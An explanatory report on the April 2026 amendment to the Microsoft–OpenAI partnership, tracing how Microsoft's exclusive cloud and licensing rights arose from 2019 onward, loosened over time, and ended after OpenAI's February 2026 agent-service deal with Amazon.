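# The end of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's models (April 2026)

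## What did OpenAI and Microsoft change on April 27, 2026?

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power and one of its largest owners, announced that they had amended their contract. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, including Microsoft's rivals Amazon and Google. Until then, OpenAI had to keep one of its main products, the API that lets other companies' software use its models, on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology through 2032, but that right is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of certain sales, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which continue through 2030, are now capped.

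The companies amended a contract they had announced six months earlier, on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

### How the two companies are tied together

Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI, licenses OpenAI's technology, receives a share of its revenue and owns part of the company. Each arrangement has its own terms, and a change in one is easy to mistake for a change in another.

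A cloud provider rents out the use of its computers. OpenAI needs such computers to train its models and to run them whenever someone asks a question. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft in turn gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI no longer had to offer it new computing contracts before going elsewhere. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), Microsoft had $625 billion of cloud orders on its books in the last quarter of 2025, and OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of them, or about $280 billion.

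Cloud providers also sell access to software. Suppose an insurance company keeps its records with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and wants a program to summarize claims letters. Instead of running its own copy of an AI model, it can send each letter to a model over an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program calls another, and get a summary back. If AWS offers the model, the insurer pays for what it uses through its existing AWS bill, under security and purchasing rules it has already settled. Before April 2026, an ordinary business could not get OpenAI's API that way. The insurer had to use Azure or go to OpenAI itself, which ran its API on Azure. Either way, it had to take on a new supplier and send its letters outside AWS.

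A license to intellectual property (IP) lets the holder use the technology itself, not just pay for a model's answers. Microsoft's rights include the design of OpenAI's models, the code that runs them and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Microsoft can build all of this into its own products. Under an exclusive license, the owner promises not to grant the same rights to anyone else. If the license becomes non-exclusive, the holder can still use the technology in the same way, but the owner can also license it to others.

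Until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other a revenue share, which is a percentage of sales. A company owes a revenue share even when it is making losses, unlike a share of profit.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, puts its stake in OpenAI at about 25 percent. It also reports that Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13.0 billion and had paid in $11.9 billion of that by June 30, 2026. Press accounts tend to say that Microsoft has invested $13 billion (Foley) or more than $13 billion since 2019 (Fortune, 2025).

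Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7 percent of its total revenue. That figure combines OpenAI's revenue share with its other business with Microsoft, such as cloud services, and Microsoft does not report them separately. Revenue from OpenAI has grown quickly since. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) put it at about $10 billion for one quarter, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue for that period.

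### The announcement, point by point

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft posted the same joint statement on their websites. It lists five points between two paragraphs expressing goodwill.

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless they need something Microsoft does not support. OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Foley reads this as Microsoft's formal approval of what OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI had agreed in the summer of 2025 to run some of its services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 it had made AWS the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft objected to that deal but did not go to court.

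Foley is partly right. Renting Google's machines differs from selling through Google, and the October 2025 agreement already let OpenAI put products other than its API on any cloud. But that agreement kept the API on Azure until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune, following OpenAI's earlier public definition, describes AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. The only exception the companies announced was for API sales to US national security customers. The April change gave OpenAI new permission to sell the API to everyone else on other clouds.

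w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* quotes a LinkedIn post by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, saying that OpenAI's products and services "will now be available across all clouds". The joint text says only that OpenAI "can" now serve its products that way. That permission does not mean the products are already on sale on every cloud, and neither company has announced a duty for OpenAI to put them all there.

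The October 2025 agreement licensed OpenAI's models and products to Microsoft through 2032, including models built after AGI, and Microsoft's IP rights were exclusive until AGI. The April 2026 changes kept the 2032 end date but ended the exclusivity immediately, whether or not AGI had been reached.

Microsoft has stopped its revenue share payments to OpenAI, a change the companies announced in a single sentence. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes the payments as a share of Microsoft's OpenAI-related revenue. When an Azure customer pays Microsoft to use an OpenAI model, Microsoft no longer owes OpenAI a cut of that sale. In October 2025 the companies referred only to "the revenue share agreement", without saying who paid whom, and neither announcement includes a rate or an amount.

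OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage through 2030, but are now subject to a total cap. Under the October 2025 agreement, they were to last until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, which could have happened soon or taken decades. The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so an early AGI finding would no longer end them. They will stop before the end of 2030 if OpenAI reaches the cap, which limits how much Microsoft can collect if OpenAI's sales grow rapidly.

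The fifth point, that Microsoft continues to share in OpenAI's growth as a major shareholder, changed nothing. Microsoft's percentage has fallen over time because when a company issues shares to new investors, existing shareholders own a smaller part of it. In October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the for-profit business, worth about $135 billion. Excluding the effect of OpenAI's then-recent funding rounds, the figure was 32.5 percent. Microsoft attributes the decline in its share over the year to June 2026 to OpenAI's reorganization and further fundraising.

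| | October 2025 agreement | Since April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sales | API on Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud |
| Launch order | None announced | Azure first, unless Microsoft does not support what the product needs |
| License to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
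| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from OpenAI technology | No revenue share |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A percentage of revenue until a panel verifies AGI; no cap announced | The same percentage through 2030, regardless of AGI, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's equity | Roughly 27 percent | Unchanged by the amendment; about 25 percent on June 30, 2026 |

### Two kinds of exclusivity

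OpenAI had promised to sell its API only on Azure and, until AGI, not to give anyone else license rights to its technology like Microsoft's. Headlines about the end of Microsoft's "exclusive rights" or "exclusive access" combine these two separate promises.

Book publishing has the same distinction. A publisher might let every bookshop sell a novel while a single studio holds the film rights, or sell the novel through one chain of shops while licensing the film, the play and the translation to whoever asks. OpenAI and Microsoft could likewise have ended either promise and kept the other, but they chose to end both on the same day.

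The two changes matter to different companies. The insurer in the example above cares where it can buy OpenAI's models, and would notice no difference if OpenAI licensed its model weights to another technology company. The license would matter to a rival of Microsoft that wanted to build OpenAI's models into its own office software. PPC Land explains that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to others, including other cloud providers, without breaching its agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft named no such licensee in April.

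"Exclusive access" describes neither promise well, because anyone with a ChatGPT account and any business that paid for the API could already use OpenAI's models. Microsoft's exclusivity applied to the channel for API sales and the rights to the underlying technology. Microsoft had already given up its position as OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, which is also called "exclusive access."

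### What remains undisclosed

Neither company is known to have published the contract, so outsiders have to work from the five points and a few passages in Microsoft's filings. In their announcement, the companies did not give the size of the cap or the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays, and they did not define that revenue. The definition could matter a good deal now that OpenAI can sell through other companies' clouds. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use an OpenAI model and Amazon keeps part of it, OpenAI's payment might be calculated on the full $100 or only on what OpenAI receives.

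Several terms in the announcement also have no public definition. "Primary cloud partner" might mean that OpenAI must buy most of its computing from Azure, or it might be a title that carries no obligation. Nobody outside the companies knows how long a product must be on Azure before it counts as having shipped there "first".

In April, the companies did not address some parts of their October 2025 agreement. That agreement gave Microsoft separate, shorter-lived rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from the license, and limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. These terms probably still stand, since the companies describe the result as an "amended agreement", but neither company has publicly confirmed this.

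Microsoft wrote in its annual report's overview of the partnership that it had "extended" the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, would continue to receive revenue-sharing payments and held rights to OpenAI's technology. The overview does not mention that the license stopped being exclusive.

More details may emerge if OpenAI goes public, because companies that do so in the United States normally have to disclose the contracts their business depends on. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed for an IPO on June 8, 2026, but did so confidentially, which lets the regulator read the filing without making it public. OpenAI has since delayed the IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

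### The terms in force in December 2026

Malik's article, which the news site ProPakistani published on July 28, 2026, says that Microsoft and OpenAI "have revised their partnership again", but it almost certainly describes the April amendment rather than a new one. Every term in the article matches the April announcement, including the license through 2032 and the capped payments through 2030, and Malik gives no date for any new agreement. The only detail that sounds new is a fall of more than 1 percent in Microsoft's shares "following the announcement", which Malik does not date.

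Microsoft's annual report supports this. The report, which includes a share count from July 23, says the companies extended their partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, and it lists no later extension. 24matins was still describing a less exclusive relationship at the end of October 2026, with OpenAI planning to buy the additional $250 billion of Azure services. Nothing since then suggests a further change, so the right-hand column of the table also describes the contract in December 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are due to stop by the end of 2030, and Microsoft's license runs for two years after that.

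## How did Microsoft's exclusivity arise, and how had it loosened by October 2025?

Microsoft built up its exclusive rights between 2019 and 2023 in exchange for money and computing power. It then gave them up in stages. OpenAI gained the right to buy computing power from other suppliers in 2025, but it could not sell its API through them until April 2026.

| Agreement | Who could supply OpenAI's computing power | Where OpenAI's API could run |
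|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Azure only (OpenAI had no API until June 2020) |
| January 2023 | Microsoft only, for research, products and the API | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI could also build some of its own | Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any supplier, except for the API | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers |
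| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud |

Much of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in early 2018, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft for abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury found he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Before the trial, the technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his claims, so the selection probably overemphasizes moments when Microsoft had more bargaining power.

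The best public record of the contracts' terms is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. The authority examined the agreements and many internal documents, but removed a good deal from the published version at the companies' request.

### Before the exclusive deal

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with AWS among its donors. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. In an August 2016 slide deck, Microsoft described OpenAI's AWS deal as $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. With that contract about to expire, Altman negotiated a donation from Microsoft of $50 million of computing over three years, and OpenAI made Azure its primary cloud that November. Microsoft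 mostly wanted the publicity, and in the slide deck it cited a "halo effect" for the launch of Azure's GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

Neither company had committed itself to the other. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 GPU servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that he would not "take a complete bath" on the deal, and OpenAI went to Google instead. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Scott also worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure.

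Scott's complaint helps explain what Microsoft later asked for. A company that only rents out chips can lose a customer to a competitor with cheaper chips, no matter how much it helped that customer grow.

### The first billion dollars

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and obtained a commercial license to its technology. A few months earlier OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise money from investors. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

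OpenAI needed the money for computers. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, testified that an early Dota 2 victory in 2017 had convinced the founders that they would "need a big computer" to get further, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) said that it could have covered its costs by building a product, but that this would have changed its focus, so it chose to license some of its technology instead. Because OpenAI had nothing to sell, it gave up very little by promising to use one cloud, and in return it got a supplier willing to design supercomputers around its research.

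In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. According to Nadella, Gates preferred to build the technology in-house. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, thought the cap on returns was too high to matter much, but she expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from the investment if OpenAI succeeded. That made exclusivity valuable, because OpenAI would have to spend more on Azure as its computing needs grew.

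Microsoft (2019) publicly described itself as OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new technology, but according to the Competition and Markets Authority, the contract initially made Microsoft "solely responsible" for commercializing the technologies that came out of the partnership. The contract also excluded AGI from Microsoft's license, so Microsoft would have lost its access if OpenAI had achieved its main goal.

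Another term, which attracted little attention in 2019, barred OpenAI from changing its corporate structure without approval from a majority of its investors, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it an effective veto. It used this as leverage six years later.

### What "exclusive" meant for GPT-3

OpenAI released its first commercial product, the API, in June 2020. The most powerful model behind it was GPT-3, which could write fluent text on almost any subject. That September, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would license the model. Microsoft (2020) wrote that it was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license GPT-3", while OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" and assured developers that they could keep using GPT-3 through its API as before.

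Both descriptions were accurate. The Competition and Markets Authority later described Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology as exclusive except for "identical rights retained by OpenAI". Microsoft could build GPT-3 into its own products knowing that other large software companies, such as Amazon and Google, could not get a similar license. OpenAI could still sell access to the model, which was its only source of sales.

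Musk tweeted that the license seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. According to notes from a Microsoft meeting the following month, Nadella told executives they needed to think about that criticism.

It is unclear how OpenAI's API fitted with a contract that left commercialization to Microsoft. The companies replaced that contract in March 2021. The new one allowed OpenAI to commercialize something, but the regulator redacted what it was. Most likely, the 2021 agreement gave OpenAI a clear legal right to make its own sales, nine months after they had started.

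Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more under the 2021 agreement, according to GeekWire, and the companies did not disclose the investment until January 2023. OpenAI was eager to make the deal. In February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of the deal, and wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The published emails do not show which terms changed.

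### January 2023: everything on Azure

By 2022 Microsoft was spending enough on OpenAI to worry about depending on it. In an email that April, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft around 1980, and Microsoft went on to take most of the profit from the PC business.

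Nadella testified in court, GeekWire reported, that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it took scarce machines away from its own AI teams. He called this a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". Microsoft therefore had good reason to insist that OpenAI's work not also go to Amazon.

OpenAI was under pressure too. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had told staff they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as large as $10 billion.

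OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and on January 23, 2023, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment, which came to $10 billion. Under the exclusivity terms, Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services" (Microsoft, 2023). The contract was due to run for about eight years, into 2030. Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy their capacity and host all its models and services on Azure. Each company could sell products based on OpenAI's technology, within limits, and each shared some of the revenue with the other.

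A memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion the company had by then agreed to invest. Nadella confirmed the figure at the trial but said the return could just as easily have been zero. He also testified, Piedmont Exedra reported, that Microsoft had left OpenAI free to sell its own technology despite the exclusive license. That turned out to be a large concession because it let OpenAI keep ChatGPT.

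### Why one supplier stopped being enough

OpenAI was already short of computing power when it signed. In mid-January 2023, Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity" that users were having a bad experience. Two weeks later, he reported that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

Exclusivity meant that OpenAI would have to wait if Microsoft could not supply enough computing, even if another company had machines available. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft's control over computing let it put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. It found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but withheld the details of that conduct from its published decision. By 2024 the supercomputers in the 2023 contract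 no longer met OpenAI's needs, and the companies had to sign additional computing agreements.

OpenAI also changed its account of the relationship. Its early submissions told the regulator that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" to its business, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI wanted looser terms, so it had a motive to stress its dependence. But the regulator also relied on Microsoft's internal documents, so the complaint about computing is hard to dismiss as a negotiating tactic.

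The arrangement had become awkward for Microsoft as well, because as sole supplier it would have had to find the money, land and electricity for whatever OpenAI wanted to do next. In BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025), a podcast interview with the investor Brad Gerstner, Nadella said Microsoft could get enough chips but did not have enough buildings with power to plug them into.

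### January 2025: first refusal on new capacity

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft announced that it was replacing its exclusivity on new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order first, but could take any part Microsoft did not accept to another company, such as Oracle. Microsoft could therefore keep the contracts it wanted without having to build capacity for every order.

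Microsoft also approved OpenAI's request to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. In return, OpenAI placed another large Azure order, whose size Microsoft did not disclose. The approval allowed OpenAI to go ahead with Stargate, which it announced the same day. Stargate was a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centers in the United States.

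OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure. OpenAI could train a model on Oracle's machines, but when a software company called that model through the API, the request still had to run on Azure. Microsoft confirmed that this rule, its own license and the revenue sharing in both directions would continue through 2030.

Microsoft had good reason to give up exclusivity over OpenAI's computing but keep it over the API. Supplying the computing meant spending heavily on data centers years before the revenue arrived. API exclusivity required no such spending, and Microsoft earned something even when a business bought from OpenAI, because OpenAI paid Azure for the hosting. OpenAI needed computing capacity more urgently than it needed new places to sell.

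### The veto and the public benefit corporation

The companies resumed negotiating within months because OpenAI needed money. On December 27, 2024, OpenAI had announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would issue ordinary shares with no cap on returns. It expected these shares to make raising capital easier. By September 2025 it had also agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations*.

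OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft's approval. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on such deals, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, but agreed that its approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion. Those rights became more powerful because SoftBank was leading an investment in OpenAI that depended on the conversion closing by the end of 2025. If Microsoft withheld approval past that date, OpenAI would lose the money.

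OpenAI also had leverage, because under the existing contract its board could declare that the company had reached AGI and cut Microsoft off from future models. Microsoft therefore had more to gain from a new agreement than good terms in return for its approval.

On September 11, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in a three-sentence statement that it and Microsoft had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. The statement included no terms, but according to GeekWire, court documents show that the companies gave themselves 45 days to settle the details and set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent.

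Microsoft and OpenAI had started far apart on what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The lower estimate from Microsoft's side makes sense if they were arguing over how to convert Microsoft's capped claim into shares, because a claim with a fixed maximum converts into a larger stake when the company is valued lower.

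The conversion closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and became a minority shareholder in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, with stock worth about $130 billion. By then, SoftBank's investment had diluted Microsoft's stake to roughly 27 percent of a company valued at $500 billion. The conversion removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now owned more of the business than the nonprofit did, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk.

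### What Microsoft gave up in October 2025, and what it kept

The companies signed a new commercial contract along with the conversion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which ended its last claim on computing work outside the API. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies. It could also release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria.

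Microsoft gained a longer license, a new Azure order, and the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI could no longer trigger the AGI terms without an expert panel's agreement. Microsoft's exclusive license and API exclusivity were still set to last until AGI.

The companies divided OpenAI's products into two groups. OpenAI could serve "non-API products," such as ChatGPT, from any cloud. API products are those that other businesses use to build their own software. Any that OpenAI developed with a partner still had to run on Azure, even if the partner was another cloud provider.

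Altman described Azure's exclusivity more narrowly in the BG2 interview three days later. He said OpenAI would keep "stateless APIs", a phrase he credited to Nadella, on Azure and distribute everything else elsewhere. A stateless API handles each request independently, so when the insurer from the earlier example sends a claims letter, the service does not need to retain the previous one. An AI agent that spends a week on an insurance case does need to keep track of documents, earlier decisions and unfinished tasks.

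But such an agent also has to call a model, perhaps thousands of times, and each call might be stateless on its own. In a February 2026 joint statement, OpenAI and Microsoft said that any stateless calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from its work with another company, "including Amazon", would run on Azure. OpenAI could therefore help a rival cloud provider build an agent product while Microsoft still hosted the model calls behind it. The October announcement doesn't include this explanation or the word "stateless", and it doesn't define "API product".

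The end date of API exclusivity was uncertain. Gerstner, the podcast's host, thought it would last until 2032 unless AGI came sooner, but Altman replied that it ran through 2030. The contract may well have kept exclusivity through 2030 or until AGI, whichever came first. That would fit both the announcement and Altman's answer, but the companies did not publish such a term.

The companies gave no reason for exempting US national security customers from the Azure rule. The reason may have been practical, since agencies that handle classified material can use only specially approved systems and cannot simply send their data to another cloud to reach a particular model. The exemption was small, but it was the first exception the companies had announced to Microsoft's control over where OpenAI sold its API.

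Six days after the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion computing contract with AWS. Amazon, which had lost OpenAI as a customer in 2016, could now run ChatGPT in its data centers but still could not sell OpenAI's API to its other business customers there.

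## Why was the October 2025 agreement reopened after six months?

OpenAI and Microsoft reopened their agreement mainly because OpenAI had promised Amazon a product that Microsoft believed OpenAI had no right to offer. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to build a service for AI agents inside Amazon's cloud. Microsoft thought this would violate its exclusive rights to the API, and by March the press was reporting that it might sue. On April 27, the companies ended the dispute by dropping API exclusivity. Each also had other reasons to want new terms, although the evidence for some of these is weak.

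### Amazon's February 2026 deal

OpenAI's November 2025 contract with AWS was for computing power. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a much broader partnership (OpenAI, 2026).

| Part of the deal | What the companies announced | Did it touch Microsoft's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Amazon invests $15 billion, then another $35 billion when certain conditions are met | No |
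| Computing power | OpenAI spends another $100 billion with AWS over eight years and uses about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity | No, unless the machines served the API |
| Frontier | AWS becomes the only outside cloud provider to distribute OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents | Possibly |
| Stateful Runtime Environment | The companies build a service for running agents on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS sells access to AI models | Yes, in Microsoft's view |
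| Custom models | Amazon's teams adapt OpenAI models for Amazon's own customer-facing products | Possibly, because Microsoft's license was exclusive |

Amazon's $50 billion investment was the largest part of a $110 billion funding round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. By then, OpenAI had promised to spend $138 billion with AWS, nearly three times Amazon's investment.

According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Amazon had to invest the first $15 billion on March 31. It could invest the other $35 billion at any time, but had to do so once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

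The contract for the $35 billion, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is also public, but Amazon blacked out the milestones and several other conditions. One readable clause ties the money to the product work. If AWS and OpenAI end their joint collaboration agreement, Amazon no longer has to invest the rest of the $35 billion. Another condition concerns an undisclosed "Specified Event", which seems to suspend the investment for as long as it lasts. OpenAI must report the event within two business days of learning about it. A lawsuit by Microsoft would fit that description, but so would many other events.

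Some journalists guessed that one of the milestones was AGI. GeekWire reported that Altman told CNBC OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". His statement rules out a contract that ends at AGI, but not a payment that AGI triggers. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July 2026, even though OpenAI had not gone public, and that Amazon did not explain why. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) puts the last two installments at $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June. A milestone would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so Amazon probably paid the $13.7 billion by choice.

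Amazon designs its Trainium chips as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. The industry measures large computing orders by the electricity they draw, and 2 gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear power plants. Under the October terms, OpenAI did not need Microsoft's consent for this order.

It was less clear where Frontier would run. OpenAI and Microsoft said on the same day that it would stay on Azure, so AWS would be selling a product that ran on Microsoft's machines, which is how The IPKat (2026), an intellectual-property law blog, read the arrangement. But OpenAI and Amazon also said that the Trainium capacity would support demand for Frontier. Both statements could be true if Frontier ran partly on each cloud, but none of the three companies explained how to reconcile them.

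### What "stateless" and "stateful" mean

The Stateful Runtime Environment caused the most trouble. A runtime environment is the software that another program runs in, and "state" is the information a system has to keep from one step to the next.

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example wants an AI agent to handle a claim for storm damage. On Monday the agent reads the customer's letter and requests photographs, which arrive on Wednesday. On Friday a manager has to approve the payment. With a stateless API, the model no longer has the letter when the photographs arrive. The insurer's programmers must store the letter, the photographs and the manager's decision, and send the model whatever it needs at each step.

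Chatbots also work this way, although they seem to remember. When a user adds a question, the model has to process the entire conversation again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims*.

With a stateful service, the provider stores the information an agent needs to continue its work. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a "working context" that would carry forward an agent's history, its progress on the task, the state of its tools and the limits on what it may do. The service would run inside the customer's AWS environment. An insurer that already kept its records there could let the agent work on them under its existing security rules, and its programmers would have much less to build.

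All the memory is in the software around the model, so each request to the model itself is still stateless.

### Could Amazon's service avoid being an API product?

The October 2025 agreement had required only OpenAI's API products to stay on Azure. According to Turner in *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights*, OpenAI maintained that it could build new products with other companies as long as it did not cross a "red line" by offering them primarily as an API. It denied that the Amazon service was a back door to its stateless models.

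OpenAI's best argument is based on ChatGPT, which also sends requests to a model, yet the companies treated it as a non-API product and let OpenAI run it on any cloud. If sending requests to a model were enough to make something an API product, almost everything OpenAI sells would be one, and the October exception for non-API products would cover very little. OpenAI could say that an insurer using the Amazon service was buying a managed agent, with the model as one component.

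Unlike ChatGPT, which is a finished product, the Amazon service was for programmers building their own software, as an API is. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, pitched it to "an AI application developer" in a CNBC interview that Amazon published. A developer at an insurer, for example, could set up an agent with no memory, send it one claims letter and get back one summary. The insurer would then have what the ordinary API provides, on AWS. OpenAI could have blocked this with technical limits or terms of use, but it did not announce any.

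According to TechSpot's summary of the *Financial Times*, Microsoft also argued that nobody could build a working business system of this size without relying on stateless API calls. The February joint statement had reserved such calls for Azure, so AWS might be allowed to host the service but not the model behind it.

The companies could have built it that way. In Network World's *OpenAI's $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, Bickley, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, said that OpenAI was trying to exploit a "loophole", but that Microsoft would still get paid if the software on AWS sent its calls to a model on Azure. But the insurer's documents would then have left AWS each time the agent called the model, so customers who wanted everything in one place would have had less reason to buy.

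OpenAI and Amazon apparently planned instead to run OpenAI's models entirely on AWS, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information. The product now available to customers supports this, though it doesn't prove what the companies would have built under the old rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* advertises agents that work "entirely inside AWS", with a runtime that handles memory and inference (running the model).

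OpenAI had a reasonable case based on the October wording alone. The February statement made its position harder to defend, at least if the model was going to run on AWS. OpenAI could still have argued that a request inside the service was not an "API call" because no customer had made it. Whether that argument would have held depends on contract definitions that neither company has published.

Amazon seems to have known that the wording mattered. Tom's Hardware relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Amazon told its staff never to say that the service "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it, and to prefer phrases such as "powered by". Amazon's public announcement does use "powered by" throughout, but the phrase is common in marketing.

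### From a joint statement to talk of a lawsuit

At first both companies said the Amazon deal did not conflict with their agreement. In a joint statement published on the day of the deal, they wrote that such collaborations "were always contemplated under our agreements" and that the October terms had not changed (Microsoft, 2026). They also called Azure the exclusive cloud provider of "stateless" OpenAI APIs.

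The word "stateless" helped OpenAI because it implied that a stateful API might fall outside Microsoft's exclusive right, while the promise to keep stateless calls on Azure helped Microsoft. An analyst named Mayham thought the statement's vagueness was deliberate, saying in a trade article reposted by longform.social that it read as if "drafted by three law firms simultaneously, and that's the point".

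On March 18, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon over their $50 billion cloud deal. Reuters summarized the story but could not immediately verify it (Tanna, 2026). Microsoft executives reportedly believed that the plan was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," said an unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's position. The service had not yet launched, and the companies were reportedly still in talks to avoid a lawsuit.

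Microsoft was more restrained on the record. Its spokesperson quoted the line about stateless APIs and said Microsoft was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of "living up to this legal obligation", according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Considers Suing to Halt Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. In the statement, Microsoft neither threatened a lawsuit nor denied that it was considering one.

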